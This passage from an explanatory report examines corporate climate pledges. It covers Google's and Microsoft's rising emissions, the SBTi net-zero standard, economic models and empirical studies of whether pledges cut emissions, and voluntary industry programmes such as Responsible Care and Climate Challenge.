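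Scope 3 figures are also largely estimates. Where a company has no data from a supplier, it may multiply what it spent by an average emissions figure for the supplier's industry. The estimate then rises with the supplier's prices and doesn't fall if the supplier cuts its emissions. Alphabet used data from its suppliers and other partners for about 2 percent of its emissions from purchased goods and services and 7 percent of those from capital goods such as servers. Microsoft reports 60 and 78 percent for the same two categories. Microsoft's figures should therefore better reflect real changes in its suppliers' emissions, and comparing the two companies' totals is risky.

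### Google after the AI boom

Google claimed to be carbon neutral from 2007 to 2022, using credits to cover the emissions it could not avoid. It then stopped counting credits and focused on the harder goal of reaching net zero across its operations and value chain by 2030. That goal includes halving its emissions from their 2019 level and running on carbon-free energy around the clock. An interviewee in Fortune (2024) likened the old approach to burning off calories through exercise without changing one's diet.

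AI data centres have since pushed Google's emissions up. In 2025 its electricity use rose by 37 percent and its emissions by 18 percent, the largest annual increase it has reported, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Emissions are now 81 percent above the 2019 level, so Google would have to cut them by 72 percent in five years to reach its target.

Google points out that its operational emissions (Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2) fell by 2 percent in the same year. The advocacy group Kairos Fellowship had already objected to a similar claim about 2024, arguing in Computer Weekly that purchases of carbon-free energy elsewhere obscured Google's real emissions. Google's reported Scope 2 emissions for 2025 depend heavily on the method, at 2.8 million tons market-based and 15.1 million location-based. But Google also signed agreements for more than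 12 gigawatts of new clean energy in 2025, and if the plants get built because of those agreements, the location-based figure will understate the effect of its purchases.

The 58 million tons of avoided emissions are weaker evidence. Google compares its actual emissions with a scenario in which it took no action, and counts measures taken "as part of normal operations". A company with Google's electricity bills would want efficient chips even without a pledge, so a large part of that total can't be an effect of the pledge.

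Google now calls its goals "moonshots" and says they were "intentionally aspirational" from the start. It has kept the 2030 date, but describing the goals this way makes it harder to accuse the company of breaking a commitment if it misses them. It also plans to count credits again from 2030, this time for removing carbon dioxide or cutting "superpollutants", potent warming agents such as methane. Halving its 2019 emissions would leave about 4 million tons a year to balance, and so far it has contracted for credits covering about 2.4 million tons in total. Under ISO's stricter definition of net zero, Google would have to cut its emissions by more than half if feasible, and could not use credits for cutting someone else's pollution.

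### Microsoft without the cheap certificates

In January 2020 Microsoft promised to be carbon negative by 2030, meaning it would remove more carbon than it emits. It also promised to remove by 2050 as much carbon as it has emitted directly and through its electricity use since its founding in 1975. By the measure it uses for the 2030 goal, it emitted 20.3 million tons in the year to June 2025, 25 percent more than a year earlier and 58 percent more than in 2020.

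Part of the latest jump in Microsoft's emissions comes from a change in what the company buys. In February 2025 it stopped buying short-term certificates and carbon removal credits from existing projects, and it no longer tracks whether it is carbon neutral. Its market-based Scope 2 emissions then rose tenfold, from 0.26 million to 2.71 million tons, while the location-based figure rose by only 21 percent, from 10.0 million to 12.0 million. If market-based Scope 2 emissions had stayed level, Microsoft's total would have risen by about 10 percent instead of 25. The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%* also attributes part of the jump to more honest reporting. The low figures of earlier years therefore made the company's record look better than it was.

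Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) calls the abandoned certificates "non-additional" and says the company would rather pay for new power on the grid. This is a damaging admission about unbundled certificates from such a large buyer. Microsoft describes the decision as "pausing" in one place and "stopping" in another, which leaves some doubt about whether it might buy them again.

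Microsoft also says it has reached 100 percent renewable electricity. Its own generation and long-term contracts covered 34.5 million of the 37.0 million MWh it used, or 93 percent, and it made up the difference by counting the renewable share of the ordinary grid. The global figure also does not show the large gaps between regions. In North America, contracts reduced Scope 2 emissions from 6.3 million tons to about 1,200 tons, but in Asia only from 3.1 million to 2.0 million.

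Microsoft still promises to become carbon negative by 2030, but its language has become less firm. Microsoft (2025) said it was "resolute in our commitment" to meeting its climate goals. A year later it wrote of staying "focused on outcomes rather than attached to any single pathway", while denying that it was lowering its ambition. To keep the promise, it has to cut its Scope 3 emissions by more than half from their 2020 level and then remove what remains, which could still be around 6 million tons a year. The removal contracts it signed in the 2025 financial year should deliver 45 million tons over three decades, an average of 1.5 million a year. That is far below 6 million, though earlier contracts will add to it.

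### What the Science Based Targets standard allows

Version 2.0 of the SBTi's standard takes effect in February 2027, and companies may keep using the previous version until the end of that year. Companies cannot use offsets to meet their targets under either version. The company in the worked example therefore could not count its 14,000 credits, but it could count many of its certificates.

The new rules on certificates are stricter about where the power comes from. According to Watson, companies must buy low-carbon electricity from the same power system in which they use it, and from plants no more than 15 years old. An earlier draft would also have made large users match their purchases to their consumption hour by hour, but under the final text annual matching is enough to meet the target. Hans and Mooldijk (2026), in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, regret that large users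 now only have to report their hourly match, with optional recognition for those who do well.

For other emissions, the standard ranks the actions a company may take. The company should first cut emissions in its own operations and supply chain. If it runs out of options there, it may support cleaner production in a shared pool of suppliers or across a whole sector, including through certificates. For example, a steel buyer whose supplier has no clean steel could pay for clean steel that somebody else receives. The company may claim this support as a contribution to changing the system, but not as a reduction in its own emissions.

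Companies gain considerable freedom in other respects. A long-term net zero target becomes optional, and some companies may leave emissions from product use out of their near-term targets. Companies can also set targets for how many of their suppliers or customers have climate plans, although Hans and Mooldijk know of little evidence that such targets work. They fear that SBTi approval will no longer separate ambitious companies from the rest. They note that under the previous version, the ultra-fast fashion company Shein already received the same 1.5°C validation as H&M, despite large differences in the integrity of their strategies.

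In return, companies must publish more and have a transition plan approved by their highest governing body. The SBTi will check their progress as well as their targets. From 2035, larger companies must pay for carbon removals equal to at least 1 percent of their emissions. A separate voluntary programme recognises companies that take responsibility for emissions they have not yet cut. At its top level, a company sets aside $80 for every ton. Companies can use carbon credits in this programme to supplement their own cuts.

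Hans and Mooldijk find no limit in the new version on the emissions a company may leave uncut when it claims net zero. This is hard to reconcile with the 10 percent limit that Beveridge & Diamond give.

### When a target is met and little changes

Suppose the company in the worked example promised to cut its market-based Scope 2 emissions by 90 percent from 40,000 tons, and did so by buying certificates for 90,000 MWh. It then builds a data centre that doubles its electricity use to 200,000 MWh, and buys certificates for 190,000 MWh. It still reports 4,000 tons and meets its target.

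The company reports the same emissions figure whichever wind farms its certificates come from. If the wind farms were already running at a profit, the emissions from generating the company's electricity have doubled, from 40,000 to 80,000 tons. If they are new and nobody would have built them without the company's contracts, emissions may hardly have risen.

A company can meet its target with little effect on the atmosphere if it may count something that would have happened anyway or leave out the emissions that are growing. The SBTi bans offsets, which rules out one way of doing this. It also limits the age of eligible power plants, but a ten-year-old wind farm still qualifies and would probably have kept running anyway. To judge whether a company's electricity purchases made a difference, an outsider needs to know when each plant was built, whether the company's contract helped to finance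 it, and how the company's location-based emissions have changed. Managers who expect the public to look only at the market-based total have a reason to buy the cheapest certificates that count. Microsoft's reported emissions rose when it stopped using such certificates.

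## Whether climate pledges cause emissions to fall

When a company's emissions fall after it makes a pledge, the pledge may not be the reason. Suppose the board of a power company decides in 2020 to close its largest coal plant in 2024, because wind and gas have become cheaper. In 2021 the company pledges to halve its emissions, and in 2024 they drop sharply. The company has kept its pledge and the cut is real, but the company would have made it without the pledge.

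Companies that make climate pledges have often already cut their emissions. Bjørn, Tilsted and colleagues (2022) reviewed 17 studies of targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative in *Can Science-Based Targets Make the Private Sector Paris-Aligned?* They found that companies setting these targets tended to already have a good reputation for managing their climate impact. One of the studies found that companies were more likely to set a science-based target if they had met ambitious targets before. Simply comparing companies with and without pledges therefore tends to make pledges look more effective than they are.

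### A model of one company's choice

Aldy and colleagues use a simple economic model to show how the effects of pledges and public policy can be confused. A company emits 100 tons if it makes no effort to cut. It makes the cheapest cuts first, so each further ton costs more to avoid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first ton costs $2 to avoid, the second $4, the third $6 and so on. If the government charges $40 for every ton emitted, the company cuts 20 tons, because any further cut would cost more than paying the charge.

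If there is no charge but the company gains $40 from each ton it cuts because customers, employees or investors approve, it again cuts 20 tons. Aldy and colleagues call this gain the corporate benefit. The table adds other combinations.

| Incentives | Tons cut | Tons still emitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Carbon price of $40 | 20 | 80 |
| Corporate benefit of $40 | 20 | 80 |
| Carbon price of $40 and corporate benefit of $30 | 20 | 80 |
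| Regulation requiring a 20-ton cut and corporate benefit of $40 | 36 | 64 |
| Subsidy halving the cost of cuts and corporate benefit of $40 | 40 | 60 |

The fourth row shows how a pledge can have no effect on emissions. The company already makes every cut that costs up to $40, so a benefit of $30 gives it no reason to cut more. If it announces a target of 80 tons, it is only describing how it will respond to the carbon price.

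That result assumes that the two incentives are alternatives, so the company responds only to the larger one. This assumption is reasonable if the company values cuts only as preparation for carbon prices. But if cutting a ton saves the company $40 in carbon charges and also earns it $30 of goodwill, it gains $70 from that cut and would cut 35 tons instead of 20. So whether a pledge can reduce emissions further under a carbon price depends partly on whether the public rewards cuts that the law has already made profitable.

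Customers may reward lower emissions whether or not the company has promised them, so a large benefit to the company from cutting emissions doesn't prove that the pledge matters. The pledge changes the outcome only if it raises that benefit, for example because a public promise gives the company more to fear from an accusation of greenwashing.

The last two rows show why nobody can simply divide the credit. In the model, the company makes some of its cheap cuts to comply with the regulation, which leaves 16 tons it would cut voluntarily instead of 20. The subsidy would achieve nothing without the corporate benefit, because the company would still pay half the cost of each cut and get nothing in return. With both, the company cuts 20 tons more than with the benefit alone, and those extra 20 tons are due to the combination.

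Companies' internal carbon prices give some idea of how closely their private incentives follow government policy. An internal carbon price is a cost per ton of emissions that a company uses when it plans investments, or sometimes charges its own departments. Aldy and colleagues list 18 American companies that have one. Several based theirs on a government's carbon tax. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries uses Singapore's, at $48.40, and the power company AES uses Chile's, at $5. A price copied from a tax is little evidence that a company is doing more than the law requires. Microsoft, however, charges its departments $15 a ton, and $100 for air travel, to pay for climate-related innovation.

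### How a comparison can mislead

Suppose two companies are identical except that the first pays a carbon price of $40 per ton and has made no pledge, while the second pays no carbon price but has made a pledge and gains $40 for each ton it cuts. Both emit 80 tons, but the second would have emitted 100 tons without that gain. A researcher who overlooks the carbon price would see the same emissions with and without a pledge, and wrongly conclude that pledges do nothing. A researcher who studies the carbon price but overlooks the pledge could likewise conclude that the carbon price does nothing.

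The error can also make pledges look more effective than they are. If only the company with the pledge pays the carbon price, and the other has no reason to cut emissions, the first emits 80 tons and the second 100. The pledge then seems to have caused a 20-ton cut that was due to the carbon price.

Difference-in-differences accounts for constant differences between companies that pledged and those that didn't, such as one group always being larger or dirtier, but not for differences in where their emissions were already heading. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups' emissions moved in parallel before the pledges. The power company with the coal plant would pass that check, because its emissions followed the same path as its competitors' until the plant closed, and researchers would wrongly attribute the drop to the pledge.

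Matching makes the companies that pledged and those that did not more alike at the start of the comparison. Researchers use traits such as size, sector, region and past emissions to estimate how likely each company was to pledge, which is called its propensity score. They then pair each company that pledged with one that had a similar score but had not pledged. Matching cannot account for unrecorded differences, such as a board's private plan to close a plant.

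Companies also pledge in different years. If researchers compare a company that pledged in 2021 with one that pledged in 2019 and is still cutting emissions because of that pledge, they will underestimate the effect of the later pledge. Newer methods avoid this by comparing each company that pledges only with companies that have not yet done so.

Aldy and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on 257 American factories and refineries in heavy industry, owned by 35 companies in their database of corporate targets. After a company adopted a target, emissions at its facilities were 0.2 percent lower than the comparison predicted, with a margin of error from a fall of about 7 percent to a rise of about 7 percent. They also found no clear effect of California's carbon market in the same data, even though that market is legally binding, so the test may have been too weak to detect modest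 effects. It also left out cuts made by closing plants, because it covered only facilities that reported emissions in every year from 2011 to 2023. They present the test as an illustration and make no claim about cause.

### The study of net zero targets

*Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) combined matching with difference-in-differences to study whether companies changed in the first few years after adopting a long-term net zero target. Most of the targets were for 2050.

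The initial sample was about 2,000 large companies, mainly in high-emission sectors, that the Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI) assesses for investors. TPI selects companies by their emissions and market value, so the sample doesn't depend on which companies volunteer to answer a survey. Among the 1,972 companies with data on targets, the number with a net zero target or similar commitment rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024.

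Dietz and Hastreiter used two sets of emissions data. The commercial provider Trucost covers about 1,600 of the companies from 2015 to 2023, and estimates the emissions of those that don't report. Its figures include Scopes 1 and 2 and suppliers' emissions, but not those from the use of a company's products. TPI's figures cover only about 200 companies, up to 2022, but are more reliable because TPI picks out the emissions that matter most in each sector and divides them by physical output, such as tonnes of steel.

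Trucost's intensity figures divide emissions by revenue, which can mislead because a company can lower its figure by raising prices without cutting emissions. Between 2019 and 2023, the average company's emissions fell by about 7 percent, while its emissions per dollar of revenue fell by about 25 percent.

Before matching, the companies that went on to adopt a target scored higher on climate management than the others, averaging 1.84 against 1.21. In the matched sample of 906 companies, the averages were 1.75 and 1.73, and the two groups were also similar in size, emissions, region and sector.

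Before companies adopted a target, their emissions moved in parallel with those of their matches. Afterwards, they generally emitted less than their matches, especially two to three years later. But the margin of error around the difference included zero in every year, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a modest cut.

The TPI data suggested a larger fall but included too few companies for matching. The fall was statistically significant for companies that adopted targets in 2021 and 2022, but not for those that adopted them in 2019 and 2020. If pledges take years to work, the earlier group should have shown the clearer effect, so this is weak evidence that pledges reduce emissions. Targets that covered Scope 3 emissions did not lead to significantly larger cuts than targets that left them out.

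### Changes in management

New equipment takes years to plan and build, so Dietz and Hastreiter also looked for earlier signs of change in how companies were run. They tracked 13 climate management practices at about 1,400 companies from 2019 to 2023. Companies with a target showed no improvement over their matches in the number of practices they had adopted, and after three years they had fallen significantly behind on TPI's five-level ranking.

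The likely reason is that other companies were catching up on the basics, such as publishing their emissions or making a board member responsible for climate policy. Most companies with targets already did these things, so they had little room to improve.

The result changed when Dietz and Hastreiter gave more weight to rare practices. In their weighted score, a practice found at 10 percent of companies counts about 22 times as much as one found at 90 percent. On this score, companies with targets came to score higher than the companies they were matched with, and the gap grew over time. They scored higher on strategy, which includes testing business plans against climate scenarios and setting an internal carbon price.

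Companies with targets were already ahead in the year before they announced them, so the announcement can't have caused that part of the improvement. Some may have privately decided to pledge and started preparing, in which case that decision could still have been the cause. Others may have been improving for unrelated reasons and then announced a target that suited their plans.

The early improvement came mainly from companies that announced targets in 2021, and companies that announced them in 2022 and 2023 showed no clear sign of it. The 2020 adopters had the largest gains after adoption, but the management data begin in 2019, too late to check whether those companies were already improving faster than others.

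Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that net zero targets are "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative". *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (2026), another version of their paper, adds that the patterns are clearest among early adopters. Their data cover at most three or four years after most of these targets were set, which is a short time to judge a promise for 2050.

### More favourable results

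In *Corporate Green Pledges*, Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2026) found a much larger fall. They used a language model to search 44,605 environmental news items, including press releases, about American companies from 2005 to 2023 for new, clear commitments to cut direct emissions significantly. One year after its first such pledge, a company's Scope 1 and 2 emissions were 9 percent lower than those of comparable companies that had not pledged, and after five years they were 14 percent lower.

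These figures come from the researchers' preferred method. They also tried two others, and ran all three with and without adjustments for company traits such as size and profitability. All six estimates for the fifth year were falls, ranging from 5 to 14 percent, so the direction is more certain than the size. Only two were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The fall was greatest in utilities and energy, while several other industries, including manufacturing and finance, had no significant fall in total emissions.

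Bauer and colleagues state that they have not shown that pledges cause emissions cuts. A company may have planned for years to decarbonise and announce its plans only just before carrying them out. They argue that a pledge is useful to investors because it shows what the company already intends to do, even if the announcement changes nothing.

*Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), a second study by the researchers who counted the outcomes of 2020 targets, had more mixed results. It covered 2,417 announcements by companies around the world between 2006 and 2023. In a simple comparison, emissions per unit of revenue fell significantly after a company's first announcement. When the researchers matched each company with three similar ones in the same industry, the average fall was no longer significant. The fall remained significant only among the third of companies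 whose share prices had reacted worst to the announcement.

Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that investors can tell which companies will follow through, and mark down their shares because cutting emissions is expensive. Share prices also fell more when a company had stronger signs of credibility, such as a thorough outside check of its emissions figures. Among companies whose share prices fell, only those that tied executives' pay to environmental or social goals went on to cut their emissions intensity significantly. The pay link may have led executives to act on the pledge, or boards already serious about cutting emissions may have introduced both the pay link and the target.

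The two studies found opposite investor reactions. Bauer and colleagues found that share prices rose by 0.14 to 0.34 percent on the day of a pledge, while Jiang and colleagues found an average fall of 0.235 percent over five days. Both teams concluded that investors treat serious pledges as credible, but Bauer's team attributed the rise to lower expected climate risk and Jiang's attributed the fall to higher expected costs. One sample is American and the other global, but the conflicting results still make the market's reaction a doubtful guide to whether a pledge is sincere.

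### Willing companies and difficult ones

Pledges could reduce emissions at the companies that make them but have little effect on total emissions. *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2023) found that companies around the world reduced their emissions after committing to do so, but that the effect on the combined emissions of all companies was small. The companies that committed, especially those with the most ambitious commitments, tended to have lower emissions already. If companies that pledge produce a fifth of all corporate emissions, and their pledges lower those emissions by 10 percent, total corporate emissions fall by only 2 percent.

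Bauer and colleagues found the opposite in the United States, where high-emitting companies were more likely to pledge. Jiang and colleagues also found that companies with higher emissions intensity were more likely to announce targets. They suggest that their result may differ from Bolton and Kacperczyk's because of the samples. Bolton and Kacperczyk used targets reported to CDP or the Science Based Targets initiative up to 2019, whereas most of the announcements in Jiang and colleagues' data came in 2021 and 2022. Pledging may have later spread from cleaner companies to dirtier ones.

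Bolton and Kacperczyk also found fewer corporate commitments in countries whose governments had made national ones. This is mildly encouraging because, in Aldy and colleagues' model, a pledge can add the most where policy is weak.

In a 2025 lecture, Kacperczyk reported that the average company was cutting emissions at a rate 5.8 percentage points below what its pledge required, according to ECGI's *When corporate climate promises don't match the numbers*. Companies with fast-growing sales were among those furthest behind. These findings do not show whether companies cut more than they would have without a pledge.

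Studies of science-based targets are divided too. In *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025) applied difference-in-differences and matching to more than 700 companies. A small group of early adopters improved four to five years after setting a target, but adopters as a whole showed no consistent improvement. Companies that already had the lowest emissions for their industry seemed to improve most, at least when the researchers defined this group as the best 20 or 25 percent, while the worst performers did not improve. Most adopters had set their targets in 2020 or 2021, and Sun and colleagues think it is too early to draw a firm conclusion.

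By contrast, *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms* (Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu, 2026) reports causal evidence that science-based targets reduce emissions. It also finds that a company's past emissions were the dominant predictor of its future performance, which makes it easy to mistake an existing trend for the effect of a target.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Type of pledge | Comparison | Result |
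|---|---|---|---|
| Aldy and colleagues | Any emissions target | Facilities of companies without a target | No detectable change |
| Dietz and Hastreiter | Long-term net zero target | Matched companies without a target yet | Mostly lower emissions, not significant |
| Sun and colleagues | Science-based target | Matched companies | Gains for some early adopters only |
| Jiang and colleagues | Target with a date, announced in the news | Three matched companies | Lower intensity only after the worst market reactions |
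| Bauer and colleagues | New commitment to cut direct emissions, announced in the news | Companies that had not pledged, with statistical adjustments | 9 percent lower after one year, 14 percent after five |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a pledge. Bauer and colleagues searched the news for significant and actionable commitments, and 88 percent of the pledges they sorted by type described investments in cleaner technology. A company that announces a new wind farm is more likely to have lower emissions five years later than one that announces only a goal for 2050.

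The estimated effect also depends on how strict the comparison is. Jiang and colleagues found that the average effect was no longer statistically significant once they compared each company with close matches. The effect in the simpler comparison may therefore have reflected differences that existed before the pledges. But matching also reduces the sample, which makes a real but modest effect harder to detect.

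The results may therefore be more compatible than they look. A true effect of 5 percent would be close to the lower estimates from Bauer and colleagues and within the margin of error of the facility test by Aldy and colleagues. No study with close matching has established or ruled out an average effect of that size.

An investor choosing between companies can use the finding that those which announce concrete plans tend to cut their emissions, even if the announcements don't cause the cuts. The finding is less useful to a government deciding whether to press other companies to pledge, because those companies may have no such plans.

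### What happens when outsiders apply the pressure

The ideal test would push some companies into pledging for reasons unrelated to their own plans. Hastreiter (2026) studied a case close to this in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* In December 2017, a group of large investors launched Climate Action 100+, a campaign to press the biggest corporate emitters to act on climate change. It chose its first 100 companies mechanically, by the size of their emissions, and they could not opt out. In 2018 it added 61 more without publishing a clear criterion.

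The campaign led to stronger medium- and long-term targets, but mainly among the 61 later additions, which investors may have picked because they seemed ready to act. It had no significant effect on short-term targets or carbon intensity. Because the pressure barely changed targets in the mechanically chosen group, the experiment cannot show how a pledge affects a company that is pushed into making one. It does suggest that outsiders can more easily obtain a distant target than a cut in emissions.

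### Three explanations for a weak early effect

If net zero targets have had little effect so far, one explanation is that companies set them mainly for appearance, which is hard to expose when the deadline is decades away. In that case, companies with targets should not improve their investment and strategy more than similar companies without them. The improvement in the harder management practices counts against the strongest version of this view, though a company can test its plans against climate scenarios without changing them.

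Companies may also mean what they say but be waiting for information. A steelmaker that intends to reach net zero by 2050 may reasonably wait to replace a furnace until it knows whether hydrogen will become cheap or a carbon price will last. TotalEnergies, the French oil company, has said that it will not move forward with a net zero transition plan because current policies are inadequate. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether such an explanation is sincere.

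A good test would be whether companies with pledges cut emissions faster than similar companies without them once the uncertainty clears, such as when a government introduces a lasting carbon price. The comparison is needed because a carbon price gives every company a reason to cut. If companies with pledges do not respond faster, the pledges were probably not preparing them for anything. Waiting also adds to warming even if a company eventually reaches its goal, because warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted along the way.

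The remaining explanation is that organisations change slowly. A target may change a company's planning first, then its investments, and only later its emissions. This would fit the improvements in strategy and Sun and colleagues' finding that some early adopters improved after four or five years. If this explanation is right, spending on cleaner equipment should rise before emissions fall, and the gap between companies with targets and matched companies without them should widen each year.

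Even a widening gap would leave some doubt about whether pledges caused the cuts, since the same slow change could have led a company both to pledge and to cut emissions. Detailed records of investment decisions would help by showing whether a company approved its cleaner plants before or after it decided to pledge. Announcements in Jiang and colleagues' data peaked in 2021, so 2026 data will be the first to show how the largest group's emissions changed over five years.

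## What happens when a whole industry makes a pledge

Companies often make a pledge together, through a trade association, a government programme or an alliance. A joint programme can bring in companies that would never have pledged alone, but it also lets each company rely on the others' efforts.

### Why companies join and why they slacken

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) compares a voluntary environmental programme to a club. Its members share a good reputation, much as members of a golf club share a course. Any number of members can benefit from the reputation at once, but outsiders can't. In return, each member is supposed to do something for the environment that the law does not require.

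Members share the benefit of each other's work, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose 50 equal-sized companies form a club. Each can spend $1 million on cutting pollution, which improves the club's reputation by an amount worth $5 million, shared equally among the members. If all 50 do so, each spends $1 million and gains $5 million. But only $100,000 of a company's gain comes from its own spending, so it would be $900,000 better off if it stopped and the other 49 carried on. Only a very large member would gain enough to justify acting alone. For example, a member that receives 30 percent of the benefit would gain $1.5 million from spending $1 million.

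The club can change this calculation by inspecting its members and expelling those that make no effort. An expelled company loses the $4.9 million it gets from the work of the others, so the threat of expulsion deters idleness if inspectors catch more than about 18 percent of offenders (0.9 ÷ 4.9). Idleness becomes harder to stop as it spreads, because expulsion takes less away. If only 24 of the other companies are making an effort, an idle member has just $2.4 million to lose, and inspectors have to catch nearly 38 percent of offenders.

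Joining also appeals most to companies with a poor record. If customers can't tell members apart, they judge each one by the average. A company that would score 2 out of 10 on its own gains by joining a group that averages 6, while a company that scores 9 may do better alone. If the best companies leave, the average falls and the next best have a reason to follow. The same problem can affect the privacy seals that websites display.

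Potoski and Prakash list three ways to keep members honest: outside audits, publication of results, and penalties. All of them cost money, and strict rules attract fewer members. Some clubs may not need penalties. Managers may work harder because they are ashamed to lag behind their peers, and a small company may fall short because it lacks expertise, in which case training would help more than expulsion.

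WasteWise, a waste-reduction programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up in 1994, shows how little some members do when nobody enforces the requirements. Members had to set goals and report their results every year. *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (Delmas and Keller, 2005) found that about a fifth of them reported in 1999, and that the EPA had not dropped anyone for failing to do so. Some of the members that didn't report may have cut their waste, but all of them could advertise their membership whether they had or not.

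### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership. Members agreed to follow more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport, but each company set its own targets. As King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short, partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

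King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which American factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987. Their data ran to 1996 and covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

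Members were dirtier than comparable companies. The association is much older than Responsible Care, so this alone doesn't show that the programme attracted polluters. But the companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out.

Members also improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members increased the rate at which they cut emissions by about 11 percentage points a year, and members by about 2. But King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. One of their tests compared each company with its own branch of the industry. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies in that test, the members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. This version of the test depends on the few companies that joined or left the programme during the period.

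The main weakness of this comparison is that companies chose whether to join. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from a company's reasons for joining by using pressures on its other plants. Suppose regulators in New Jersey press a company to clean up its plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs the company less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. A company joins as a whole, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to be included too, but the pressure in New Jersey gives the company no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana.

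The final version of their study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent. Pollution was falling by 4 percent a year across all plants, so the increase equalled about four years of lost progress. An earlier version found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and found an increase of 7 to 9 percent in only some of its tests, so the evidence that membership brought no benefit is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The method could also wrongly attribute pollution to the programme if companies under pressure in one state moved their dirtiest production to another.

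The same two researchers found that Responsible Care did much better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. When they matched similar plants instead, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents, which would still save $180 million a year. The programme probably did better on accidents because companies have good reasons of their own to follow its advice on them. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

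### What outside certification changed

Defenders of Responsible Care replied that the critics were describing an old version of it. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), one defender pointed to a new management system and a new security programme with outside verification. The association had also overhauled the programme because membership no longer set a company apart. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that by 2002, laws covered 75 percent of the activities that Responsible Care had originally asked for, up from 13 percent in 1988.

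From 2005, every member had to have its management system certified by independent auditors. If a lack of checking had been the main problem, members' emissions should then have fallen compared with those of other chemical companies. The finished version of that study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions.

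What the auditors checked helps explain this result. To pass, a company had to show that it had procedures for setting and reviewing environmental goals. It did not have to reach any particular level of emissions. Auditors can stop members from ignoring the rules, but that does little to reduce emissions if the rules let companies pollute as much as before.

### How the 33/50 programme lost its good name

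The EPA's 33/50 programme, which aimed to halve releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995, had a clearer goal than Responsible Care, although the goal was national and no company had to adopt its own target. About 1,300 companies joined, and the agency announced that the country had reached the goal in 1994, a year early. The first major evaluation, *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999), studied the chemical industry and found that members had cut their toxic releases by more than non-members, after allowing for differences between the two groups.

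In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) studied 19 industry groups and reached a different conclusion. They attributed the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 to a trend separate from the programme, though the programme may have attracted some of the worst polluters. (Neha Khanna is not the Madhu Khanna of the earlier study.)

The EPA recognised a whole company as a member even if only one of its plants took part, so the other plants could share the credit without promising anything. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) examined 2,034 plants at 197 listed member companies, comparing plants that had made their own commitment with plants that had not. Bigger polluters were more likely to commit, but commitment made no difference to a plant's releases of the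 17 chemicals.

Public recognition went to the company, so an individual plant had little to gain from its own promise. The result is therefore strong evidence about promises that bring neither reward nor punishment, but weaker evidence about how membership affected companies as a whole. The dispute also continues. A 2009 study by Bi and Madhu Khanna, which also included plants whose parent companies had never joined, found that participating plants did reduce their releases significantly.

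### Early and late joiners of Climate Challenge

A programme's average effect can hide large differences between its members. In 1995 the US Department of Energy and the associations of American electric utilities launched Climate Challenge, partly in the hope of making greenhouse gas regulation unnecessary. Each utility chose its own commitment for 2000 and could leave at any time without penalty.

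Delmas and Montes-Sancho, in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 133 investor-owned utilities. They classed utilities that signed at the opening ceremony in March 1995 as early joiners, and those that signed between the end of that year and 1998 as late joiners.

| Group | Utilities | Earlier spending on the environment | Emissions per unit of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
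| Early joiners | 61 | Highest | Fell significantly more than at non-members |
| Non-members | 51 | In between | Basis for comparison |
| Late joiners | 21 | Lowest | No significant difference from non-members |

Members as a whole did not improve significantly more than non-members, but early joiners did. Delmas and Montes-Sancho estimate that a utility with the average 1995 emissions of 0.67 tons of carbon dioxide per MWh would have cut them by 38 percent, to 0.418 tons, by 2000 if it had joined early.

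The late joiners look like the free riders that club theory predicts. They had spent a smaller share of their costs on the environment than even the utilities that never joined. Staying out had also become embarrassing, and a utility could avoid criticism for it simply by signing. Nine months after the programme began, the Council on Economic Priorities, a non-profit group, put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly because it had not signed up.

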